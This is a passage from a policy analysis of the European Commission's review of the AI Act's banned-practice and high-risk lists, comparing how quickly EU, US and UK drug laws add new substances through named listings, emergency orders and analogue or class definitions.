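The first row includes privacy violations, copyright disputes and military uses of AI. Most incidents in the second row involved medical devices or self-driving vehicles.

The Commission then checked whether the remaining 1,140 or so incidents fitted an existing entry. Some of the Article 5 group did, such as cases of emotion recognition at work. Others had too little information to judge. A "considerable number" involved similarly harmful practices that the bans did not clearly cover, and the Commission singled out scams and sexual deepfakes, including deepfakes of children.

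A large share of the incidents in the Annex III group probably fitted a listed use already, such as scanning CVs or flagging people on housing benefit for fraud. Others involved uses that the Commission judged less risky than the listed ones, including cameras that detect traffic offences. The Commission singled out political disinformation campaigns among the incidents that fell within a listed area but matched no listed use.

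### One gap and several uses to monitor

The Commission would consider banning a practice outside Article 5 only if it undermined EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws did not fully address it. It concluded that AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images might meet both conditions. Article 5 already banned some systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but systems that generate such material do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

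The review appeared 13 days after Parliament and Council had provisionally agreed to ban such systems, but part of its finding had reached Parliament earlier. Bertuzzi reported on 11 March 2026 that the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for an explicit ban by then, so the letter may have supported their efforts but did not prompt them.

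The Commission decided to monitor the other uses. The table shows the main ones.

| Use | Who or what raised it | Why the Commission did not propose a change |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions and therapy chatbots | One government; consultation | Most therapy chatbots fit no listed use; existing bans may cover the most harmful |
| Scams and financial fraud | Incidents; consultation | Article 5 may apply if the financial harm is significant |
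| Debt collection | Consultation | It wanted to see how widely companies use such systems and what harm they cause |
| Tenant screening | Consultation | Guidelines might clarify whether Annex III covers it |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Other laws address part of it; guidelines might clarify the rest |
| Addictive design | Consultation | Existing bans and consumer law may cover the worst cases |
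| Licences and permits | One government | Scant evidence of high risk |

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act if the evidence is strong enough and the use falls under an existing area heading. It noted that debt collection could fall under the fifth or eighth heading, and tenant screening also relates to an existing one. Most AI companions do not, and the Commission left the headings out of this review, so it could not have listed most companions however strong the evidence was.

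Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, considers the short passage on therapy chatbots the most revealing part of the review, because these products have a record of harm but remain outside the high-risk class. The Commission answered that medical device law applies to chatbots that claim to treat a condition, and that disclosure rules may reduce some of the risk from the others. Telling people they are talking to a machine is unlikely to help much if they already know this and depend on the chatbot anyway.

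The Commission also left "monitoring" vague. It made its AI Office responsible for working with national authorities to collect data, but did not say what they would measure or what result would prompt a change. For debt collection, it could have asked large energy and telecoms companies how many customers their AI systems contact, and set a number of complaints that would trigger an assessment.

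### Old data and missing sources

The incident data ended 354 days before the review appeared, and the consultation closed 306 days before. Both ended months before Grok's image-editing feature led to the surge in sexual deepfakes on X.

The early cut-off makes the finding on deepfakes more impressive, because the Commission identified the gap using only incidents that came to light before June 2025. The method worked in this case, but the Commission took too long to publish. It could have published the finding well before Grok's new feature appeared, even if it had missed its August 2025 deadline by two months. It is less certain that this would have changed anything, because lawmakers had known about sexual deepfakes for years.

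The shares in the incident analysis may partly reflect news coverage, because the OECD monitor often splits one event into several entries and the Commission does not describe merging them. The Commission also does not say how many people classified the incidents or how often they agreed.

The Commission could address both problems by publishing its classification of each incident. Other researchers could then remove duplicates, repeat the sorting and see whether the results changed. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for the Act as a whole in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*. They argue that the EU should adapt its open data practices to help everyone involved learn faster, because authorities face a lot of uncertainty and AI changes quickly.

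The Commission left out hypothetical incidents, which it defined as incidents that had not caused harm when reported. This sensibly excluded the predictions about distant risks that the OECD monitor mixes with real events, but it could also exclude near misses. Article 7 allows the Commission to consider well-founded concerns about likely harm, so an event that nearly injured someone should count as evidence.

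The Commission concluded that AI for independent learning did not in most cases pose a high enough risk, partly because it had found no incidents involving such systems. News-based databases are a weak basis for that conclusion. A learning app may steer a pupil towards easier material for years without the pupil ever knowing, and newspapers are unlikely to report it.

Usage data from AI providers could have filled some of these gaps, but the Commission did not use it, or providers' misuse reports, or an organised horizon scan. The Commission's AI Office later met companies that had signed a voluntary code for general-purpose models. At that meeting, on 17 July 2026, the office explained how studying the use of a released model can help to assess its risks, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Usage data could also show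 how many people use a general chatbot as a companion and how quickly that number is growing.

### The case for waiting

The Commission had good reasons to be cautious. Many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would supply evidence from enforcement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the official list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight of the 27 member states. Without inspections or court cases, it was hard to tell whether an existing ban covered a harmful practice such as an AI-assisted scam.

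Adding an entry too early would also have drawbacks. Gasiola and colleagues describe classification as weighing the harm a system could cause against the burden of regulation on companies and authorities. Some critics think this burden is already too great. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only allowed more time without fixing this. On that view, each new entry would apply flawed requirements to more products.

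A mistaken entry could also be hard to reverse. Before removing a use from Annex III, the Commission must show both that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection. This gives the Commission a reason to want solid evidence before adding one.

Waiting for the Act to take effect will provide more evidence about listed uses than unlisted ones. From December 2027, the high-risk rules will require logs and incident reports from providers of listed systems, but not from a company that sells an unlisted debt collection system. The Commission has asked national authorities to look out for systems that fall within a listed area but don't match any of its entries. This would help, but only after enforcement begins.

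The wait could also be long. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate Article 5 properly only after the prohibitions had applied for at least a year. They had already applied for more than 15 months when it published the review, but the enforcement rules did not begin until August 2026, so a full year of enforcement will not be complete until August 2027. If the Commission also wanted a year of experience with the Annex III duties, it would have to wait until December 2028.

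The Commission could have accepted that the evidence was too thin for new entries and still asked companies for figures on the uses that worried it most. That would have cost companies far less than new legal duties, and it would have given the next review better evidence than more news reports.

### What the draft guidelines settled

In the review, the Commission left several questions to forthcoming guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It had published a draft the day before. The guidelines had been due by 2 February 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) answer some of the questions from the consultation, often by confirming that a use falls outside Annex III.

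**Tenant screening.** A system that produces credit scores to help decide who can rent a home is high-risk, even if a credit agency produces the score and a landlord uses it. But the European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, so a tool that predicts whether a tenant will damage a flat or complain about repairs seems to fall outside the creditworthiness entry.

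AI companions that work through language are not specifically listed as high-risk. A companion that infers users' emotions from their voice or face could count as high-risk, because Annex III covers emotion recognition from biometric data. A text-only version of the same product would not fall under that entry, although users might become just as attached to it.

**Political disinformation.** A chatbot that a political party uses to persuade voters is high-risk. The Commission leaves foreign manipulation of elections to other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, because it says Annex III exists to make legitimate systems safe. Annex III's entry on elections also excludes tools that only draft political advertisements for a party to review.

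Some respondents wanted Annex III to cover more of the systems that keep critical infrastructure running. Under the draft, however, a system counts only if it protects against physical harm and its user is an operator that a member state has formally identified as critical. Systems used solely for cybersecurity do not count.

The draft is stricter on general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may be hard to satisfy, because many providers promote their products for areas such as recruitment and legal research. The rule could bring more general chatbots under existing entries, but it would not cover a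 use that has no entry.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, while SRD Rechtsanwälte notes that there is no formal timetable.

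The examples of systems just outside each entry show where a seller could avoid the high-risk duties by making a small change to a product. A detection team could track those products first, especially in areas where the Commission has received complaints.

### Signs of a second review

The Commission said in its first review that the next one was due in 2026, but there was little public sign of it by early December. On 16 November, the AI Office asked the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, to discuss possible topics for future advice. Members could choose between AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The office also presented recent developments in AI, including incidents.

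Two days later, national governments told the AI Board about their experience with the prohibitions, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both discussions could supply evidence for a second review, but neither account mentions one. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

AI companions were chosen as a possible topic, which suggests that the office has kept its promise to follow them. But in November, ten months after California's first companion law took effect, the forum was still deciding whether to work on them. If the second review appeared on 31 December 2026 and its incident data were as old as the first review's, the data would end on 11 January, before most of the year's lawsuits and new state laws on companions.

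## How fast drug laws can name a new substance

Many drug laws have the same weakness as the EU's AI lists. They ban substances by name, so a chemist can alter a molecule slightly and sell the result until lawmakers add it. Some countries also ban whole chemical families, but the EU's list of new drugs names each drug individually. Authorities have recorded the dates of changes to drug lists for decades, so drug control is a good test of how quickly a list can grow when officials are trying hard to keep up.

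The change to the molecule can be tiny. The stimulants 4-MMC (mephedrone), 3-MMC and 2-MMC contain the same atoms, with one small group attached at a different point on a ring. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2025) reports that the Netherlands banned 3-MMC in October 2021 and that European suppliers began importing large quantities of 2-MMC from India the following year. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) calls such switching a "reactive replacement strategy". Sellers also change labels, and some have marketed drugs as "plant food" to avoid medicines law, much as an AI company can choose which purpose to state for its product.

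### From a seized powder to an EU-wide warning

The EU created its first system for detecting new drugs in 1997, after the sudden popularity of ecstasy surprised governments. Its Early Warning System now covers new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that the 1961 and 1971 United Nations drug conventions do not control but that may pose risks similar to those of controlled drugs.

Most cases begin when police or customs officers seize a powder and a laboratory cannot match it to a known drug. A national office called a focal point then sends the chemical data and the circumstances of the find to the EMCDDA (renamed the EUDA in 2024), according to the agency's guidelines. If the substance meets the definition, the agency formally notifies every country in the network. Even if no law changes, laboratories elsewhere can then add the substance to their routine tests and hospitals can stock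 an antidote.

The agency then watches for signs of harm, such as poisonings, deaths and larger seizures of the drug. If it becomes concerned, it places the substance under intensive monitoring, and countries must report new cases faster.

The system received notifications of 50 new substances in 2025, according to the EUDA, compared with about 100 a year in 2014 and 2015. *Synthetic opioids* (Kiorri, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 substances are being monitored, including over 100 synthetic opioids. Very few are banned across the EU. Of the 676 substances notified between May 2005 and November 2018, the EU formally assessed the risks of 23 and banned 18 (fewer than 3 per cent). UN bodies were assessing the other five at around the same time.

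Since its powers grew in July 2024, the agency has added two faster tools that it can use before a substance is banned. Under the EU regulation published on EUR-Lex, national focal points must immediately report any serious drug-related risk. The agency can then send targeted warnings to national authorities through its European Drug Alert System, which it launched in 2025. It also carries out threat assessments, which quickly evaluate what is happening, what could happen if nobody acts, and how to respond. The first pilot assessment covered highly potent opioids in the Baltic region.

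Some signals do not depend on police. For example, scientists measure drug residues in city wastewater, which shows consumption without identifying individuals. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness* (2025) reports that cocaine residues rose between 2023 and 2024 in more than half of the cities with data. But a laboratory usually has to know which chemical to look for, so wastewater analysis can miss new drugs, much as fixed labels in AI usage data can miss new uses.

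Drug-checking services test samples that users bring in and can compare what people thought they had bought with what they received. Services in seven countries found 2-MMC in 1,902 samples by the end of 2024, all but two of them since 2022. In about 1,500 cases, the seller had passed it off as another drug, mainly 3-MMC. A survey of users would have missed most of these cases, because the users did not know they were taking 2-MMC.

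### The EU's deadlines

The Commission bans a substance by adopting a delegated act that adds it to the EU's legal definition of a drug, since a warning alone does not ban it. Each country then applies its criminal law to trafficking in the substance. A reform adopted in 2017 set the current deadlines, which have applied since November 2018.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The drugs agency writes an initial report | 5 weeks from its requests to other EU agencies for information |
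| The Commission decides whether to request a risk assessment | 2 weeks |
| The agency's Scientific Committee assesses the risk | 6 weeks |
| The Commission adopts a delegated act | No fixed limit |
| Parliament and Council can object | 2 months |
| Countries change their laws | 6 months from entry into force |

The fixed periods add up to about 11 months (13 weeks plus eight months). Another 20 days normally pass between publication and entry into force. EMCDDA's *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs* (2017) notes that countries previously had 12 months to change their laws, so the reform shortened that step alone by six months.

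The regulation that now governs the EUDA keeps the five-week, two-week and six-week deadlines. It allows six weeks for initial reports on several similar substances, and the Commission can extend a risk assessment if the agency needs more research. It also rules out an assessment if the substance is an active ingredient in an authorised medicine, and usually does so if the World Health Organization has published a review and a recommendation.

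Several steps have no fixed deadline. Countries must report new substances "without undue delay", according to the 2017 text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)547* (2017). The Commission must also adopt its act "without undue delay" after the risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). The agency can monitor a substance for any length of time before starting an initial report, so the 11-month total begins only when the agency decides that the substance is worrying enough to start one.

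### Two drugs in the same procedure

Swedish customs seized about 100 grams of 2-MMC in Stockholm on 14 March 2014, and the agency notified the network on 8 May. German police had already seized some in 2013. China, the original source, banned the drug in October 2015, and it almost disappeared from Europe. Authorities recorded only nine powder cases, totalling 39 grams, from 2018 to 2021, but 1,902 cases totalling 45.7 tonnes from 2022 to 2024, nearly all of it imported from India through the Netherlands.

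The EUDA began intensive monitoring of 2-MMC on 10 July 2024 and started its initial report on 28 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) gives most of the later dates. The agency delivered its risk assessment on 27 May, the Commission adopted the ban on 14 October, and countries had until 12 July 2026 to apply it. By the time of the assessment, laboratories had confirmed 2-MMC in eight people who died. All eight had also taken other substances, and the countries did not report how much 2-MMC contributed to the deaths.

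Cychlorphine, a synthetic opioid, spread much faster. Swedish police seized less than a gram on 14 August 2024, and the EU drugs agency (EUDA) issued a notification about it on 24 February 2025. EUDA (2026) records 31 deaths with confirmed exposure by the end of March 2026, 24 of them in Estonia. Investigators judged that the drug had caused or contributed to 17 of the 31 deaths, and countries did not report its role in the others. The agency links the drug's spread partly to China's July 2025 ban on nitazenes, another family of opioids.

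*Commission decides to ban two harmful new synthetic opioids* (European Commission, 2026) announced the ban on cychlorphine and a related drug on 7 December 2026. Parliament and Council can still object. *EU bans synthetic opioids tied to 30 deaths over two years* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that countries will have six months after the measure enters into force to criminalize trafficking in the drugs. The last figure in the cychlorphine column below assumes that the remaining steps take as long as they did for 2-MMC.

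| Stage | 2-MMC | Cychlorphine |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish seizure to notification | 55 days | 194 days |
| Notification to start of initial report | 3,949 days | 415 days |
| Start of initial report to Commission decision | 228 days | 236 days |
| Commission decision to deadline for national laws | 271 days | About 271 days |
| Total | 4,503 days | About 1,116 days |

Once the formal procedure began, the opioid linked to 31 deaths reached a Commission decision no faster than the stimulant linked to eight deaths. The difference in total time came almost entirely from how long the agency monitored each drug before the procedure began. Much of the wait for 2-MMC was reasonable because hardly anyone was selling it. Counting from the start of intensive monitoring in July 2024 gives a fairer total for 2-MMC of 732 days, or about two years.

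The agency met its deadlines for 2-MMC, taking 88 days from starting the initial report to delivering the risk assessment. The Commission then took 140 days to adopt the ban. If the Commission had also faced a two-week limit, the ban could have applied about four months earlier.

Cychlorphine shows how much harm a drug can do during a year of monitoring. In Latvia, laboratories found it in 6 per cent of used syringes collected in November and December 2024, and in 56 per cent of those collected a year later, which is equivalent to doubling in just under four months. All but one of the 31 deaths happened after the agency began monitoring the drug intensively in March 2025. An earlier ban might not have prevented them, since people who depend on opioids could have switched to another one, but the signals were available early enough to start the formal procedure sooner.

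National laws can fill part of the gap. By spring 2025, 21 of the 27 member states controlled 2-MMC. Sweden had listed it in June 2015, 15 months after the Stockholm seizure. But a country that has not banned a drug can supply the others, and the Netherlands, where most of the imports arrived, did not control 2-MMC until July 2025. Luxembourg also had no ban in spring 2025, and its government proposed adding the drug in the *Projet de règlement grand-ducal portant modification du règlement grand-ducal* (2026).

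### How long listing usually takes

The table uses official dates for five drugs to show the rough range of times to a ban decision. It counts from formal notification to the Commission's decision, after which about nine more months can pass before every country has to enforce the ban. The EMCDDA dates the notification of 3-MMC to September 2012, and the EUDA dates the notification of 4-BMC, another stimulant, to September 2011.

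| Drug | Type | Notified | Commission decision | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonitazene | Opioid | August 2019 | September 2020 | About 1 year |
| Cychlorphine | Opioid | February 2025 | December 2026 | 1.8 years |
| 3-MMC | Stimulant | September 2012 | March 2022 | 9.5 years |
| 2-MMC | Stimulant | May 2014 | October 2025 | 11.4 years |
| 4-BMC | Stimulant | September 2011 | October 2025 | 14.1 years |

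The median is 9.5 years, but five hand-picked cases cannot establish a typical interval. The intervals for the opioids were shorter partly because very small amounts can kill. 4-BMC, like 2-MMC, became scarce for several years and then returned. The calculation also leaves out the many substances that the EU never banned, some of which disappeared without causing much harm. A proper study would follow every substance notified in a given year and record which ones caused harm, which ones the EU banned, and when.

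### Emergency bans in the United States and Britain

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily ban a substance if necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". Section 811(h) of Title 21 of the US Code requires it to publish a notice at least 30 days beforehand. For a permanent listing, the government must weigh eight factors and obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department. For a temporary order, it must weigh only three: the pattern of abuse, its scale and significance, and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year while it works on a permanent listing.

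The opioid isotonitazene allows a direct comparison with the EU. US laboratories found it in the blood of people who died from August 2019 onwards, the month the EU's agency notified it. By 18 June 2020, when the DEA published notice of a temporary ban, toxicologists had confirmed the drug in at least 18 US deaths. The ban took effect on 20 August, 63 days after the notice and about a year after the first of those deaths.

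The European Commission adopted a ban on 2 September 2020, 13 days after the US order took effect. But it published the ban in November, and EU countries then had six months to act, so some could wait until about the middle of 2021. Both authorities took roughly a year to decide. The US emergency procedure saved most of its time after the decision, because the order applied across the country as soon as it took effect.

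In Britain, the Home Secretary can issue a temporary class drug order after consulting an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, or receiving its recommendation. The order can take effect at once, but it lapses unless both Houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days, excluding long recesses. It lasts up to 12 months and bans making, importing and supplying the drug, but not simple possession. Britain first used the power in April 2012, against the ketamine-like drug methoxetamine, about a month after the Home Secretary asked for advice. It made the ban permanent in February 2013. The EU did not ban methoxetamine until September 2014.

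| | EU | US temporary order | UK temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Initial report and full risk assessment | Three factors | Expert council's advice |
| Wait after the decision | 2 months for objections, then up to 6 for national laws | None after the 30-day notice period | None |
| Expiry | None | 2 years, or 3 if extended | 12 months |

An expiry date makes it safer to ban a drug on thin evidence, because a mistaken ban ends unless someone can justify keeping it. A temporary ban can still do harm while it lasts. In the US, a temporary order places the drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, which makes it harder for scientists to study the drug while the government is trying to assess its risks.

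### What an AI use lacks

The drug system has four features that help authorities to list a substance quickly.

Two laboratories can compare chemical data to establish that they have found the same drug, although some laboratories still cannot distinguish 2-MMC from 3-MMC. An AI use has no chemical structure, so two regulators looking at a tool that scores tenants may disagree about whether it is a new use or a kind of credit scoring. They would need a written definition covering the purpose, the user and the people affected, with test cases that anyone could repeat.

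EU countries must report a new drug even if it has not hurt anyone, but the EU AI Act has no equivalent duty for new AI uses that have not yet caused serious harm.

The EUDA's Scientific Committee is a standing body that assesses new drugs using a fixed set of questions. When evidence on a drug is scarce, it can rely on evidence about similar drugs. The Commission banned 4-BMC although countries had reported no deaths and no confirmed poisonings, partly because closely related stimulants were already under international control. Article 7 of the AI Act also involves comparing a new use with those already listed, but no expert body is responsible for doing so within a set time.

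Article 7 sets no deadline for the Commission to propose a new entry and provides no emergency procedure. Its standard objection period is a month longer than the one for drugs.

Copying all four features would not guarantee speed. Even with samples, reports, an assessor and deadlines, banning 2-MMC took 4,503 days from the Swedish seizure, compared with 2,719 days for nudification apps. For AI, a deadline would be more useful if it ran from the regulator's first credible report rather than from when officials chose to open an assessment. It could require officials to assess the use, ask for more evidence or give reasons for waiting, so that "monitoring" would not continue indefinitely by default.

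A fast ban is also easier to justify for a drug such as 2-MMC, which has no known medical use and few legitimate uses outside laboratories, than for the many new AI uses that help some people and harm others. But an Annex III entry does not ban a use, so a mistaken entry would usually do less harm than a mistaken ban.

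## Laws that cover substances by structure, effect or purpose

A law can cover a drug that nobody has made yet if it describes the substances it controls instead of naming each one. The United States treats a drug that closely resembles a listed one as if it were listed, and it bans a whole family of chemicals structurally related to the opioid fentanyl. Ireland and the United Kingdom ban the sale of almost any substance that alters the mind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon.

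Once a rule covers substances by structure, effect or purpose, the time to coverage (from a substance's first appearance until the law applies to it) falls to zero. The time to first enforcement can still be long, because an authority has to show that a particular substance fits the rule's description. These rules also differ in legal certainty, meaning how reliably people can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and in the substitution that follows, when sellers or users move from a controlled item to a similar uncontrolled one.

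### Similarity: the US analogue law

Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, in 1986. The law treats a drug intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug, the strictest US category, if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect that is substantially similar to or greater than that of a listed drug, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

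The statute joins these tests with "or", so a literal reader could conclude that a substance needs to pass only one. Concentrated caffeine might then count as an illegal stimulant. An appeals court ruling on FindLaw cites several courts that avoided this result by requiring both a similar structure and a similar effect.

The Act covers new analogues even before anyone discovers them. Its "substantially similar" test is difficult to apply in court because two molecules can share a core but differ in what is attached to it, and the Act provides no scale for chemists to decide which differences matter.

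This problem ended *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a prosecution in Colorado's federal district court for distributing alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET). According to a case note archived by Erowid, a website about drugs, scientists had no consensus on whether AET's structure was substantially similar to those of two listed hallucinogens. Judge Babcock held that the definition was void for vagueness as applied to AET. This constitutional doctrine requires criminal laws to give fair warning and guard against arbitrary enforcement. He dismissed the case but left the Act in force for other substances.

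The DEA then moved to add AET to the list using its emergency scheduling power, in a 1993 notice also archived by Erowid. The drug company Upjohn had marketed AET as an antidepressant in 1961 and withdrawn it within a year because of a dangerous blood disorder.

However, an appeals ruling published on Justia rejected the vagueness argument, even though the defendants relied on *Forbes*. The Supreme Court's opinion in *McFadden v. United States*, decided on 18 June 2015, shows how much prosecutors must prove under the Act about each seller as well as each drug.

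Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", recreational powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. The store's owner bought them for $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. Some labels read "not for human consumption", and others stated that the product contained no controlled substances or their analogues. After investigators arranged five purchases from McFadden, a jury convicted him on nine counts. The trial judge had told jurors that McFadden had to know he was distributing a substance with effects similar to a controlled drug's, and to intend that people consume it.

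The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the government can prove the required knowledge in two ways:

- The defendant knew that the substance was controlled, under either the ordinary drug schedules or the Analogue Act, even without knowing what it was.
- The defendant knew the specific features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that the Act existed.

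The court sent the case back for the appeals judges to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict. It also observed that a knowledge requirement reduces the problem of vagueness, since it protects people who do not know what they are selling. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always suffice. He challenged readers to say which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

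JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that the ruling could make convictions harder. But prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a seller's attempts to hide the business. A label that borrows the Act's wording may also suggest the seller knew about the law.

The larger problem is that the work starts again with every substance. Prosecutors need chemists to compare structures and pharmacologists to compare effects, often for a drug that nobody has formally tested on people. The defence can call its own experts, and one jury's finding that a powder is an analogue does not bind the next jury. Four years after the investigation in McFadden's case began, the courts were still settling what the government had to prove. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) asked the Supreme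 Court to take another case involving the words "substantially similar", 38 years after Congress wrote them.

The Act's effect on substitution is hard to measure. Bath salts were on open sale 25 years after it passed, so it did not stop sellers from trying new stimulants. Sellers might have tried more without it, but there is no comparable country without such a law to compare with.

### Class definitions: fentanyl and its relatives

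Until February 2018, US authorities could control a new variant of fentanyl only by listing it individually or treating it as an analogue. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports the DEA's view that treating substances as analogues may control them less effectively in practice. On 6 February 2018, the DEA used its emergency power to place a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I.

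The class consists of molecules that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five specified kinds of change. Once a laboratory has identified a molecule, it can check it against the definition, and experts don't have to argue over whether it is similar enough or what it does to the brain. This gives chemists and prosecutors much more certainty than the analogue test. A new variant that fits the definition is illegal as soon as it exists.

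Making the class permanent took far longer than creating it. Congress repeatedly extended the emergency order before the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* became law on 16 July 2025. The class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. That appears to have prevented the DEA from using its normal procedure for permanent control, which requires evidence about a substance's risks. China, where many suppliers are based, has controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class since 1 May 2019.

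The 2025 US law also allows the Attorney General to publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but a substance's absence from this list "does not negate" its controlled status. The list can therefore help laboratories and sellers recognise covered substances without creating a loophole when it is out of date.

Critics object that the definition covers both too much and too little. It may include inactive substances, and a useful compound within the class would start under the strictest controls. Some critics also worry about long mandatory sentences for people who did not know what they possessed. Several bills would have created a quick way to lift controls on substances that turned out to pose little risk, but the 2025 law has none, so the DEA or Congress would have to use the ordinary procedures.

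Congress made research on Schedule I substances easier. A scientist already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can start work on another Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying the DEA, if the project has federal funding or approval as a drug trial. If an eligible scientist isn't registered, the agency has 45 days to grant a registration or begin the process of refusing it. A registered Schedule I researcher who is already studying a substance when it is added to Schedule I can continue while applying for permission.

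A more serious gap is that the class does not cover potent opioids called nitazenes, because their structure differs from fentanyl's. Chemists first developed nitazenes as possible painkillers in the 1950s, and an underground manufacturer could find them in old scientific papers. The US deaths involving one of them, isotonitazene, date from August 2019 onwards, three months after China's fentanyl controls took effect.

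Nitazenes then spread in Europe. According to the EUDA, authorities detected 380 nitazene tablets in 2022 and more than 50,000 in ten countries in 2024. That is equivalent to doubling about every three and a half months, although a few large seizures can dominate such totals. Reuters reported that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before.

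The order of events fits substitution, but it does not prove that the fentanyl controls caused the rise. A heroin shortage could have the same effect, and EUDA has said that the Taliban's ban on growing opium poppies could leave a gap for synthetic opioids. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what manufacturers were making before and after each ban, or compare markets that depended on different suppliers.

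China later controlled ten nitazenes individually, then banned the whole family in July 2025. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* reports that the ban may be redirecting the market, and that laboratories have identified nine new members of a different opioid family, the orphines. But one orphine, cychlorphine, had reached Sweden about eleven months before the ban, so the ban cannot explain its arrival.

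A class ban covers small changes to a known molecule, so sellers who want to stay outside it must find another chemical family. It is unclear whether this slows them down. EUDA's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* counts 95 new synthetic opioids in Europe since 2009, including seven that countries reported in 2025. Even if fewer new drugs appear, deaths could rise if each one is stronger.

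The Modernizing Drug Enforcement Act of 2019, a proposal in Congress, would have defined the class by effect, covering substances that activate the mu opioid receptor, the site in the nervous system through which morphine works. Nitazenes also activate this receptor, so the law would have covered them despite their different structure. But authorities would have had to test each new molecule's action as well as identify it.

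### Effect: the Irish and British bans

Ireland's Criminal Justice (Psychoactive Substances) Act 2010 goes further and defines substances by their effects, without reference to any known drug or receptor. It bans selling a substance for human consumption if it can stimulate or depress the central nervous system and cause hallucinations or a significant change in behaviour, thinking or mood, or if it causes dependence. The law took effect in August 2010 and was aimed at "head shops", which sold new drugs openly.

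The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, has a broader test. A substance qualifies if it affects someone's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, even if the change is not significant. Without exceptions, this definition would cover coffee and beer, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicinal products and drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act.

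Producing or supplying a covered substance is punishable by up to seven years in prison. Possessing one for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Shops | 31 head shops closed and 332 retailers stopped selling new drugs within six months |
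| Use | A considerable fall among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24; no significant change among under-16s |
| Street supply | Street dealers became the main source, especially of synthetic cannabinoids |
| Price | Rose, according to mostly qualitative research |
| Poisonings | Enquiries to the poisons service fell, but the fall began before the ban |
| Deaths | Fell in England and Wales; rose significantly in Scotland |
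| Prisons | Use stayed widespread and in some cases increased |
| New substances | Continued to appear |

Police began enforcing the Act quickly, making 186 arrests in the first three months and 492 in the first six. By the time of the review there had been about 270 prosecutions. Authorities made little use of the Act's milder tools, such as notices ordering a person to stop. The 28 English and Welsh police forces that supplied figures had issued nine notices in total.

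Some of the shops had closed before the ban. In Scotland, retail sales had almost ended by the time the Act took effect, after an operation against sellers in October 2015. The authorities in Northern Ireland had used consumer protection law. In one officer's area, 14 of 24 shops shut in the week before the Act took effect, before police could deliver a warning letter. Existing general laws had achieved much the same result as the ban in parts of the UK, though the prospect of the ban probably contributed to some closures.

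It is also hard to tell how far the ban changed use and harm. Because it covered the whole country at once, the Home Office had no comparison group. In December 2016, seven months after the ban began, the government moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids from the new Act to the older, stricter one. The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?* cites official figures showing that deaths from new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but either law or something else could have caused that fall.

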